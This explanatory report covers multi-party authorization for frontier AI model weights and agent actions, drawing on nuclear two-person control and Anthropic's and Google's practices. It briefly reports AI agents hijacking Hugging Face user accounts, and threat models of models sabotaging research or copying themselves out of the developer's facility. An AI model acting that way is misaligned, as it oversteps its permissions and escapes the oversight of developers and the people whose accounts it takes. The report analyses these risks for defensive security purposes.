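# Multi-party authorization for frontier AI weights and high-stakes AI actions

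## What multi-party authorization means and what it protects

Multi-party authorization requires at least two independent people or bodies to approve a sensitive step before it can go ahead. Banks use it for vaults, and armed forces for nuclear weapons. AI companies, security researchers and policy analysts now propose it for the most capable AI models. They want it to protect the files that make up a model from theft, and to require several people to approve consequential actions that AI systems take or make possible.

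The rule dates back to at least 1855, according to *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at the US weapons laboratory Sandia. That year, a railway company shipped gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks and kept the keys in different towns.

### What a stolen copy is worth

An AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, puts the size of the largest models in terabytes and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs far less. RAND estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Thieves who get the weights therefore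 avoid the cost of training, which is nearly all of the expense. They still need computers and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights.

Stolen weights also escape the developer's safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own machines can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and fix a fault for every user at once. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machines. Safeguards that the developer trained into the weights remain in the copy, but whoever holds it can train them out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) contrasts this with tricking a model through prompts, which may produce unsafe output for a while but doesn't give the attacker an unrestricted copy to pass on.

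Nobody can recall stolen model weights, just as nobody can recall weights that a developer has deliberately published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that hosting sites can delete a published file, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it and post it elsewhere.

RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of model theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a competent thief has good reason to stay quiet and a victim may too.

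Secret weights also lose value over time. The same experts estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best models with public weights. If that is right, guarding a given set of weights mostly delays others' access to a comparable model, perhaps by a year. How much that delay matters depends on what the model can do.

### Why one person is the problem

Without an approval rule, anyone with permission to read the weights can copy them without anyone else's involvement. The weights are then only as safe as the least reliable of these people and the least secure of their accounts. Here, an insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, is coerced by an outsider, or has their account taken over by one. RAND's list of 38 ways to get at model weights includes tricking staff out of their credentials, bribing or extorting them, and planting a candidate in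 a job. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about the more exotic attacks but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

The risk depends on how many employees have access as well as on how trustworthy they are. Suppose each authorized employee has a one in a thousand chance, in a given year, of becoming a thief or losing control of an account. With 100 such employees, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 9.5%, which supports RAND's advice to cut the number of people with access. An approval rule limits what a single hijacked account can do, because the account can only produce a request, which a second person sees.

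AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending payments, can also hijack accounts. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), agents from OpenAI hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as early as May 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's facility as a distinct form of insider threat.

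Requiring several people to approve access to weights does not protect the other things an insider can steal. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a listening device in a conference room that executives use. He entered no plea at his first court appearance, and OpenAI reported no indication that he had improperly accessed weights. If the allegation is true, he was trying to listen in on conversations. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish weights, which a company can gather on a few secured servers, from the know-how behind them, which sits in code, documents, chat and people's heads. Approval rules are far better suited to protecting weights than know-how.

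### The vocabulary

Two-person control is multi-party authorization with two approvers. *Frontier Model Security* (2023), from the AI company Anthropic, calls it "two-party control", and NIST, the US standards body, mostly calls it "dual authorization". NIST's glossary definition of *dual authorization* requires the presence and actions of at least two authorized people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task. That last condition is easy to overlook but provides much of the protection. A second approver who cannot understand the command on the screen still forces a hijacker to break into one more account, but will not catch a colleague who deliberately enters the wrong command.

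Two-person integrity is the physical form of the rule and means that nobody may be alone with the protected thing. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to the rooms that house the most sensitive systems, where two authorized people must be present at all times. The terms overlap in use, and NIST's definition of *two-person control* includes continuous surveillance of material by two people, which is closer to integrity. The two differ in how long the second person must be involved. If a manager approves a technician's visit to the server room and then goes home, two-person control is satisfied even though the technician is alone with the servers.

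Larger groups need a threshold. Under an M-of-N threshold, any M of the N key holders can authorize a step, for example any two of three. A key holder is a person or body that can give one of the required approvals or holds part of the required secret.

Split knowledge means dividing a secret so that no single holder knows or can use the whole. The telecommunications standards body ATIS gives a loose and a strict version in *split knowledge*. In the loose version, no one person knows all of the secret, while in the strict version, a part taken alone conveys nothing about the cryptographic key that the parts produce together. If two guards each hold six digits of a twelve-digit combination, they meet the loose version, but either guard has only a million possibilities left to try instead of a trillion. Under the strict version, holding one part would not narrow the possibilities. NIST's *Key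 share* defines parts that meet the strict standard with a threshold, so that any k of the n shares produce the key and k−1 of them reveal nothing about it.

### Three ways to enforce it

A procedural rule tells people to ask for approval. It is easy to introduce but works only as long as people follow it. Pedersen found an early complaint about this in a 1904 report by a committee of American bankers. Safe deposit boxes took two keys, the customer's and the company's, yet attendants often handled both, sometimes with the customer out of sight. The bankers blamed courtesy and laziness. Security for the gold shipment of 1855 failed in a similar way. The locks were sound, but one key lay in an unlocked cupboard in Folkestone, where a thief took a wax impression of it, and a railway employee supplied an impression of the other. The thieves opened the safes on the train and took out gold, and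 nobody noticed the loss until bank officials weighed the boxes in Boulogne.

Software can refuse to act without a second person's approval. At Anthropic, nobody has standing access to critical systems; an employee asks a coworker for access, with a reason, and the access expires. Pedersen describes a stricter design called ISE-T, by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh. Two administrators separately make the same change on copies of the system, rather than one approving the other's work, and the change takes effect only if the results match. When the researchers asked test users to plant a back door, each user built a different one in a different place, and the system caught them all. Two administrators could still defeat ISE-T by agreeing on a back door beforehand. Under any design, a maintainer who can rewrite the software's check without anyone else's approval can also bypass it.

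A cryptographic rule doesn't depend on a check that someone could rewrite. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the decryption key into shares, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, so no administrator can open the file without enough of the people who hold shares. This protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once the holders have assembled the key and a machine has decrypted the weights to run the model, whoever controls that machine may be able to read them, so other defences are needed at that stage. If too many holders lose their shares, even the owner cannot open the file. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues accept either software workflows or split knowledge for operations on the most sensitive weights, but not a purely procedural rule.

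### Three things to gate

Proposals for "multi-party control of AI" can mean quite different things, depending on which step needs the approval.

Copying or reading the weights is the narrowest action that multi-party authorization covers. Few people have a good reason to do it, because most uses of a model do not require free access to the full file, as RAND points out. Requests should be rare, and the approver's question, why the file needs to go anywhere, is fairly simple.

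Using or changing a model covers a wider range of actions than copying it. An employee with access to an internal version that lacks the public filters can misuse it without copying anything, and an employee who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards or plant new behaviour in it. Staff run and adjust models all day, so requiring two signatures for every use would bring work to a halt. The company has to limit the rule to particular steps, such as releasing a new version or switching off a safeguard, and the rule's effectiveness depends heavily on who chooses those steps.

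The third candidate is a single action by an AI agent, such as a payment or a command on a live system. An action is gated if the agent may not take it until the required people have approved it. Thousands of requests may arrive, each one different, and the approver has to understand what each action will do in its setting. The Hugging Face break-ins belong in this category, and a rule about copying OpenAI's weights would not have affected them. A rule about agent actions would have helped only if the agents could not bypass it.

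Approval for one of these does not cover the others. Two executives who approve a model's release have not approved the bank transfer that an agent built on it makes a month later. But the second and third gates depend on the first, because someone who has copied the weights can run the model, retrain it and deploy it as an agent without anyone's approval.

### The price of a second key

Requiring more approvers makes theft harder but also slows ordinary work. If we assume that key holders fail independently, we can calculate the size of both effects with basic probability.

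Suppose an attacker has a 0.05 chance of getting any one key by theft, bribery or hacking. Under a two-of-two rule, the attacker needs both keys, so the chance of success is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, a twentieth of the risk with a single holder. Under a two-of-three rule, the attacker can succeed by getting exactly two keys, which can be any of three pairs (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007125), or all three (0.05³ = 0.000125). The total chance is 0.00725, nearly three times the two-of-two figure.

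Now suppose each holder is unavailable with probability 0.1, because of illness, travel or a lost key. Two-of-two needs both people, so it blocks legitimate work with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, almost twice as often as a single holder. Two-of-three blocks it only if at least two holders are missing, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Adding the third key holder therefore reduces security modestly but cuts the probability of a delay to about a seventh.

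For any M-of-N threshold, an attacker needs at least M keys, and work stops when more than N − M holders are missing.

| Rule | Attacker gains enough keys | Legitimate work blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Two of two | 0.0025 | 0.19 |
| Two of three | 0.00725 | 0.028 |
| Three of five | 0.0012 | 0.0086 |
| Any two of twenty | 0.26 | practically never |

Three-of-five beats two-of-two on both counts, but it requires vetting five people and looking after five keys. The last row is more worrying. A rule that lets any colleague approve any other's request is convenient, but in a team of twenty it is a two-of-twenty threshold. With these numbers, an attacker would control at least two accounts about a quarter of the time, which is worse than trusting one well-chosen person. The 0.05 is only illustrative, and real figures may be much lower, but the number of possible approvers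 clearly matters as much as the number of signatures.

An emergency bypass, which lets one person act without the usual approvals when time is short, has a similar effect. If any of three holders can use it, the attacker needs only one of the three keys, and the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. Some organizations will want a bypass anyway. In guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST asks organizations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where public safety may require an immediate response.

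All of these figures come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if one holder's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Two approvers who share an employer, a boss, a brand of laptop or a misleading display may well fail together. If they always did, the two-of-two figure would rise from 0.0025 back to 0.05. How independent real key holders are is an empirical question.

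## Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The US armed forces have tried for more than sixty years to keep nuclear key holders independent of one another and able to catch each other's mistakes. AI proposals borrow from their rules, which are called the "two-person rule" and the "two-person concept". These rules combine two-person integrity for the weapons with an M-of-N threshold for launching missiles.

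### The official definition

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure, as under NIST's definition of dual authorization, and both must understand the safety and security requirements that apply to the task.

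The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) defined who could serve on a two-person team. Each member needed a reliability certificate, safety training, knowledge of the task and an assignment to perform it. Two people with only interim certificates could not form a team, and a guard at the entrance could not pair up with someone inside. A full two-person team had to escort any visitor who lacked the right qualifications.

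The Air Force marks out "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical components. Under the 2013 instruction, a violation occurred as soon as a lone person in such a zone had the opportunity to tamper, so supervisors didn't have to prove intent or find damage. The instruction allowed someone to use a lavatory inside the zone unobserved, as long as the lavatory gave no access to the weapon and the rest of the team knew where that person was.

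The rule for launch codes is stricter. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) forbid any individual, courier team or installation team from holding a combination of codes and devices that reveals the information needed to enable or launch a weapon. Two-person control within each team would not stop a pair of couriers from conspiring, so the rules also split knowledge between teams.

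Commanders may deviate from many of these rules when handling a weapon in an emergency, for example when a fire threatens it. But even in an emergency, no one may fire a nuclear weapon, or hand one to an ally's forces, without a valid order.

### How a crew launches a missile

Two officers sit in each underground launch centre for the Minuteman III, the US land-based nuclear missile. According to Nuclear Companion, a website on nuclear weapons, each centre is responsible for ten missiles, and five centres form a squadron.

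The sequence starts with an order that only the president can give. At an older Minuteman site described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the crew would hear an alarm and then a coded message. The officers would check that the message was genuine and unlock a small red safe holding two launch keys. Under the Air Force's current rules, both officers must authenticate the order before either begins to enable or launch a missile. A forged order therefore has to deceive two people, although both check the same message.

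Next, the crew uses a code to enable the missile. In an interview with Wiese for an Air Force base (*The myth of the big red button*), Major Christopher Picinni, a code controller, compared this step to cocking a pistol. The two officers then turn their controls at the same moment. At the older site, the key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both. Picinni described a key and three switches that the crew must turn simultaneously, which takes four hands.

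These steps produce only one "launch vote". A second crew in another centre has to repeat them and send a second vote before the missile launches. At the older sites, the second vote could also come from an airborne command post. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* puts the whole sequence for the earlier Minuteman II at under five minutes and the flight to the target at 30 minutes.

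Other crews can also cancel a launch. At least two centres in a squadron must normally monitor each missile and be able to send it an "inhibit" command, and a crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must start sending the inhibit command immediately. The rules set a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes to give the monitoring crews time to notice and stop a launch command sent by only one crew. This implies that such a command can eventually take effect if nobody cancels it, presumably so that one crew could still retaliate after an attack had destroyed the others. Picinni's statement that one crew can't launch by itself therefore seems to hold only if another crew is there to cancel the command.

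In peacetime, the Air Force covers this gap. If only one centre can still monitor and inhibit a squadron's missiles, the crew there must clear the launch codes from their equipment and keep only the code that cancels launches. If they don't, technicians lock the missiles' safety switches by hand.

The votes form a two-of-five threshold in which each vote requires both officers in a crew. If an attacker has a 0.05 chance of controlling any one officer, as in the earlier example, the chance of controlling both members of a crew is 0.0025, and the chance of controlling at least two of the five crews is about 10 × 0.0025² = 0.00006. If each officer has a 0.1 chance of being unavailable, a crew has a 0.19 chance of being unable to act, but the chance that fewer than two crews can act is 0.19⁵ + 5 × 0.81 × 0.19⁴, or about 0.0055. Compared with relying on a single crew, requiring two of five makes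 a wrongful launch about 40 times less likely and a failed launch about 34 times less likely. The calculation assumes independent failures and ignores the codes, the timer and the inhibit commands.

The armed forces want nuclear weapons to always work when the president orders their use and never detonate otherwise. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, mentions that insiders call this the "always/never rule." Some features of the missile system help ensure that an authorized launch happens even if some crew members dissent. Several crews can override one that tries to block the launch, and an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio if every crew on the ground is compromised.

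One of the two crew members may sleep while the authenticators, the materials for checking an order, are locked away and the seals on the equipment are intact. Both must be awake if the authenticators are accessible, someone may have compromised a code, the blast door is unsecured, or a visitor is in the room (with narrow exceptions for senior commanders). A two-person team inspects the seals at every change of crew, or every 24 hours if the crew stays on. Under the 2013 instruction, the people who stored and accounted for the seals could not install them, which made it harder to replace a broken seal unnoticed.

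### Coded locks and a key held elsewhere

Two people who guard a nuclear weapon could agree to use it, or armed attackers could take it from them. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. The people with the weapon don't have the code until a higher authority sends it. Using the weapon therefore also requires the approval of someone far from the storage site, whom conspirators or attackers there can't reach.

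In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for all US nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). Documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials feared an ally might seize a weapon or a mentally ill person might try to fire one. In a set of slides, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) identified control over allies as the original motive and listed terrorists and rogue or pressured US troops among the people the locks now also guard against.

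In NATO, the lock supplements a division of custody between governments. A US unit keeps the weapon, while an allied unit may have the aircraft to deliver it. According to the Department of Defense manual, the US unit hands over the weapon only after valid orders arrive through both US and NATO channels.

Intercontinental missiles and missile submarines use codes at the level of the whole weapon system. Their crews, too, need a code from outside before they can launch. If all ten officers in a missile squadron decided to start a war, they would still lack something they needed, provided that the codes stayed secret. (A former launch officer, Bruce Blair, reported that the missile codes were for years all zeros, which the Air Force has denied.)

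The department's manual describes the locks on warheads as a way to *delay* deliberate unauthorized use. A thief would have time to work on a stolen weapon, so some warheads also carry devices that detect tampering and disable critical parts. Guards still have to recover the weapon before the thief gets it to work.

### The people and the setting

Requiring two approvers adds little protection if both are unfit. The Personnel Reliability Program screens everyone who handles nuclear weapons or controls access to them. Officials investigate candidates' backgrounds, assess their health, read their personnel files, check their qualifications and interview them. Those who pass are evaluated for as long as they hold the post.

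Temporary problems could also keep crew members off nuclear duty. *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) describes how commanders removed crew members while they used medication that carried a warning against driving. A relative's medical treatment could also lead to removal if it might disturb the crew member's concentration. Inspectors could fail a unit for running the program badly, and some commanders lost their jobs over it.

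Even a reliable person may act under threat. *Nuke Field Vigilance*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article, describes a scripted security routine in which everyone who enters a missile site affirms that nobody is forcing them. Crew members repeat the routine before they enter the launch capsule.

Screening also makes the second officer less likely to stop a bad order. Wiese explains that the program weeds out both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force is selecting for obedience to valid orders. The second officer is a check on the first officer and on forged messages, but the Air Force doesn't want that officer to be a check on the president.

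According to Wiese, crews also train three days a month on war orders, three on the weapon system and three on the codes. Some of this training takes place in a simulator, with simulated fires and security emergencies. The senior officer continues to teach the junior one on shift.

This effort is feasible partly because there is so little to guard. The US keeps its Minuteman missiles at three bases, each with three squadrons, and each squadron has five launch centres. That makes 45 centres, with 90 officers on duty at any time. The weapons themselves are physical objects that people can count, seal and surround with guards. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a crew can treat every real launch order as extraordinary. But this also means that exercises and tests are the only evidence of how a crew would respond to a real order.

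### Two lapses

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale in Louisiana, where the missiles were to be retired. All twelve should have carried inert warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber stood on the tarmac overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Louisiana the next day and was there for hours before anyone noticed the mistake. For about 36 hours, nobody responsible for the six warheads knew where they were.

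Air Force investigators found that airmen had skipped required checks at several stages. An officer in the bomber's crew had the last chance to catch the error at Minot, but inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the ones without nuclear warheads. A Defense Science Board panel that reviewed the case in 2008 blamed more than a decade of declining attention to the nuclear mission. Several people had handled the missiles at each stage, but their presence did not prevent the error. The airmen assumed that earlier teams had done their checks, and each skipped check made it more dangerous to skip the next.

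The second case concerns supervision rather than custody. In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. The inquiry soon implicated more than 90 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. Some had texted answers to each other, and others had known about it and kept quiet. Investigators found that commanders had judged officers by whether they got perfect scores, so people who could have passed honestly cheated to score 100%. The Air Force removed nine commanders.

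The same pressure to cheat had made the evidence of competence unreliable for dozens of officers at once, and a colleague who knew about the cheating had a reason to stay silent. Nobody came close to launching a missile, and the officers may well have known their jobs.

### The president decides alone

The two-person rule applies to the people who carry out an order to use nuclear weapons, but not to the president, who gives it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) traces the president's sole authority to the constitutional role of commander in chief. The president may ask military advisers for their opinion, and they must then transmit and implement the order. An earlier edition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, stated explicitly that the president does not need agreement from them or from Congress.

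When a missile crew authenticates an order, it confirms that the order is valid but not that it is wise. Military law obliges officers to obey only lawful orders, so a general who hears the president's reasons might refuse, but two lieutenants underground receive a coded message without reasons and have minutes to act on it. The president's part in the process is also vulnerable to carelessness, if former officials are right that presidents have mislaid the card with their authentication codes.

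The main argument for sole authority is that time is short. An intercontinental missile arrives about half an hour after launch, and detecting it and briefing the president take up part of that time. If a second official had to consent, the death, absence or hesitation of either person could prevent retaliation. An enemy who knew this might be more tempted to strike first, since killing either one could be enough. Defenders of sole authority can also argue that the president is elected and answers for the decision, while most of the officials who might be given a veto are appointed.

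Critics reply that sole authority conflicts with the Constitution and that presidents can make mistakes. The Office of Senator Markey published a letter to President Biden arguing that only Congress can declare war and that a nuclear first strike is plainly an act of war. *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025*, a summary by Rep. Scott Peters' office of a bill he sponsors, warns that the present arrangement leaves few safeguards against an ill-conceived strike. In May 2026, during the war with Iran, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that President Trump showed many of the psychological characteristics that can lead to unwise nuclear use. Sole authority is most dangerous if such a judgement is ever right about a president, because no rule requires anyone else to agree to a strike.

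The argument from time is much weaker for a first strike that a president has planned for days than for retaliation, and reformers have drafted their bills accordingly. Peters's bill, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, would deny funds for a first strike unless the secretary of defense had sent congressional leaders a certification no more than seven days beforehand. According to Peters's office, the secretary would have to certify that the strike was valid and legal, with exceptions so that the country could still defend itself and its allies against nuclear attack. A Senate bill goes further and would require Congress itself to authorize the strike under a declaration of war, according to Congress Docket's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*.

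One bill would give the second key to the secretary of defense, and the other would give it to Congress. The president chooses the secretary and can dismiss one who refuses to certify, so the secretary is not very independent. Congress is independent, but a public vote would warn the enemy and could take weeks.

The hardest case for either bill falls between retaliation and a planned first strike, when radar shows incoming missiles but none has landed. The Senate bill defines a first strike as one made without confirmation of a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. If confirmation means an explosion, the president would have to wait for one and might lose US missiles on the ground. If a radar warning is enough, the president could still act alone on a false alarm, when a second opinion would be especially valuable.

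Neither bill has become law. The House bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, and Congress Docket shows no action on the Senate bill since its introduction in January 2025. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

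## Anthropic's two-party control and the practice of other AI companies

In July 2023, Anthropic proposed two-party control for all the systems that companies use to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced AI models. Employees would have no standing access to critical production systems and would have to give a coworker a reason each time they requested temporary access.

As precedents for two-party control, Anthropic cited vaults that two people must open with two keys, and review rules in manufacturing, food production, medicine and finance. It did not cite nuclear weapons. Its examples resemble the daily work of an AI company more closely than a missile launch does, because a food factory has to keep producing while someone checks the work, and engineers at an AI company need their production systems every day.

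According to Anthropic, large technology companies already used two-party control against their most advanced attackers, and even young AI companies could afford it. Anthropic suggested that governments require it of AI companies and cloud providers seeking public contracts. Because many AI companies rent their computers from US cloud providers, this requirement would affect much of the industry even before lawmakers regulated AI directly.

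Anthropic was itself still introducing these controls at the time. Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights. Employees would instead get temporary access with as few permissions as possible, which would require a hardware device, a justification and another employee's approval.

### One request for access

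Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working version of multi-party authorization. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards that the company introduced in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, although it had not established that the model needed the safeguards.

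Suppose an engineer needs to read a weights file to find out why a copy of the model is behaving strangely. She first proves her identity with a physical security key, a small device that she connects to her laptop, and writes down why she needs access. A second person has to authorize the request at the time she makes it. If that person agrees, the system gives her access that expires automatically after a limited period.

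Each step deals with a different weakness. A thief who has tricked the engineer out of her password still lacks the physical key. The second person can question the written reason, and investigators can later compare it with what the engineer did. Because she needs fresh approval each time, someone who takes over her account today can't use a permission left over from last year's project. Security staff also have fewer open accounts to watch because access expires.

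Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, which makes the expiry of approvals more useful. In a hypothetical case, the weights take up two terabytes, the limit is 10 megabytes per second and each approval lasts four hours. An engineer could then send out at most 144 gigabytes per approval, about 7% of the weights, and would need 14 approvals to send out all of them. In 2025, Anthropic called its bandwidth controls preliminary and expected to reach sufficiently low limits only over time.

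The public description leaves open who may act as the second person, which matters because the earlier calculation showed that accepting approval from any of twenty colleagues can be weaker than trusting one well-chosen person. The second person also doesn't have to watch the engineer work, so in nuclear security terms the rule provides two-person control but not two-person integrity.

Approvers may become careless if nearly every request is legitimate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it suspected this happens to employees who review commands from its coding agent, since hardly any of those commands are malicious. People who approve access to weights might do the same, although they probably see far fewer requests.

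### Changes to the code

An engineer who can rewrite the approval software can bypass approval. Anthropic therefore added rules in 2025 for the code around its weights and security systems. Some changes need additional reviews, every change needs a cryptographic signature that shows who made it, and a designated team is responsible for each critical part of the code.

To keep engineers productive, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. Claude also helps review minor updates to changes that have already passed review.

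An AI reviewer can read every line without getting tired, but it may not be an independent second party. If an engineer uses Claude to write a change and Claude also reviews it, Claude could miss the same error both times. Someone who tampered with the reviewing model could weaken the review of many later changes. The risk is modest as long as Claude handles only routine changes and people review the rest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists automated review of infrastructure code among the company's safeguards but does not specify which changes also need a human reviewer.

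Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls. It did not publish how many there were or whether any affected the two-party rule. Even a few could matter, because an attacker will look for any account the rule exempts.

Nearly three years after the 2023 proposal, Anthropic had also only partly reached its goal of eliminating standing access. In April 2026, it began a company-wide effort to strengthen security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic reported that the effort reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

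### The insiders whom the standard left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard promised strong protection against criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and employees, and against state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. But on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard, the company excluded "sophisticated insiders" and state-compromised insiders from that promise. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

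Anthropic classifies insiders as "sophisticated" by their access rather than their skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access to them, and all other insiders are "basic". Every employee who can file a request under the two-party rule is therefore sophisticated, and Anthropic does not promise in its standard to stop any of them from stealing the weights. The rule may well stop a dishonest engineer, but Anthropic claimed only that it made a hijacked account less likely to expose the weights.

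The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the exclusion. For weapons, Anthropic worried mainly about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also judged that employees did not significantly affect the risk, because relatively few might be able to steal the weights. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic worried mainly that the models would sabotage work inside the company, which they could do without being stolen.

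The argument about weapons has a gap, because one thief who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded copy. Even a few possible thieves can therefore lead to many users. Anthropic could reply that an insider would more likely sell the weights to a competitor or a state, which would keep them private. This seems plausible if the thief wants money, but Anthropic would be guessing at the thief's motives.

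*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post about the Responsible Scaling Policy, raises a separate objection. Anthropic offers its models through the clouds of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI. The standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at these three companies. Some of the companies' employees can physically access the machines that process the weights.

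Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider has two possible readings. It depends on access and doesn't mention an employer, so it could include a cloud company's technicians and executives, in which case the standard would not cover attacks by them. But the definition appears in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which suggests it means Anthropic's own staff. On this second reading, Anthropic has promised to withstand attacks by a rival that owns the building and the machines in it.

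Its ability to keep that promise depends largely on the machines. Cloud companies design servers so that their own operators cannot read a customer's data. Sceptics reply that people with unlimited physical access to a computer have often got around such designs. Anthropic requires its partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including code review by several people, protection against insiders and approval for access to deployed models. These controls should work better against a rogue technician than against senior executives who could order their staff to change them.

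### Anthropic's position in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and stopped defining safety levels by lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. It still excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. In 2025, it had argued that its models did not warrant protection against them, but in the February risk report it instead conceded that such protection required security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

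Anthropic repeated the exclusion in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. The company also said that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet keep out sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.

Anthropic said in February that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights "and other sensitive resources". This is broader than the 2025 description, which covered only weights, but vaguer than the 2023 proposal, which covered every system for developing and running the models. Other controls limit what an attacker can do after an approval. Privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights. The company's systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials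 are valid.

Requiring a second person to approve access to weights doesn't stop people from using a model without permission, because they can use it without requesting the weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, as ai.rud.is recounts. They could use one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed the weights.

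In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic sets a much stricter standard for models that could fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It recommends that their developers prevent even malicious insiders with the highest level of access from using them to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that restrict everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and declines to commit to it alone. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, the company said it had reached the threshold for such models, based on what it expects from future models.

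Anthropic's own plan relies more on surveillance. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. This monitoring could expose two employees who approve each other's dishonest requests, which an approval rule alone cannot do, but the weights may be stolen before anyone reads the alert.

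### Google, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google used multi-party authorization in its general engineering before AI companies applied it to weights. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book by Google engineers, recommends that software hold a sensitive command until another person approves it. The book also warns that if everyone in a large organization uses the same kind of centrally managed workstation, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into a second and supply both approvals. It suggests requiring a further approval from a separate, hardened device such as a phone.

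Google has a similar rule for code. Before a program can run in its data centres with access to sensitive data, an automated check looks for evidence that someone other than the author reviewed the code. This makes it harder for an engineer acting alone to get the data by writing a program that fetches it.

Google DeepMind applied the idea to weights in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. One of the framework's security levels, "lockdown of unilateral access", would prevent people outside the core research team from reaching the raw weights on their own, except where the business needed it. The core team, who know the models best, would therefore have more freedom than everyone else. The lockdown was planned for models that reached certain capabilities, and Google DeepMind did not claim to have it in place already. Later versions of the framework refer to RAND's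 security levels instead.

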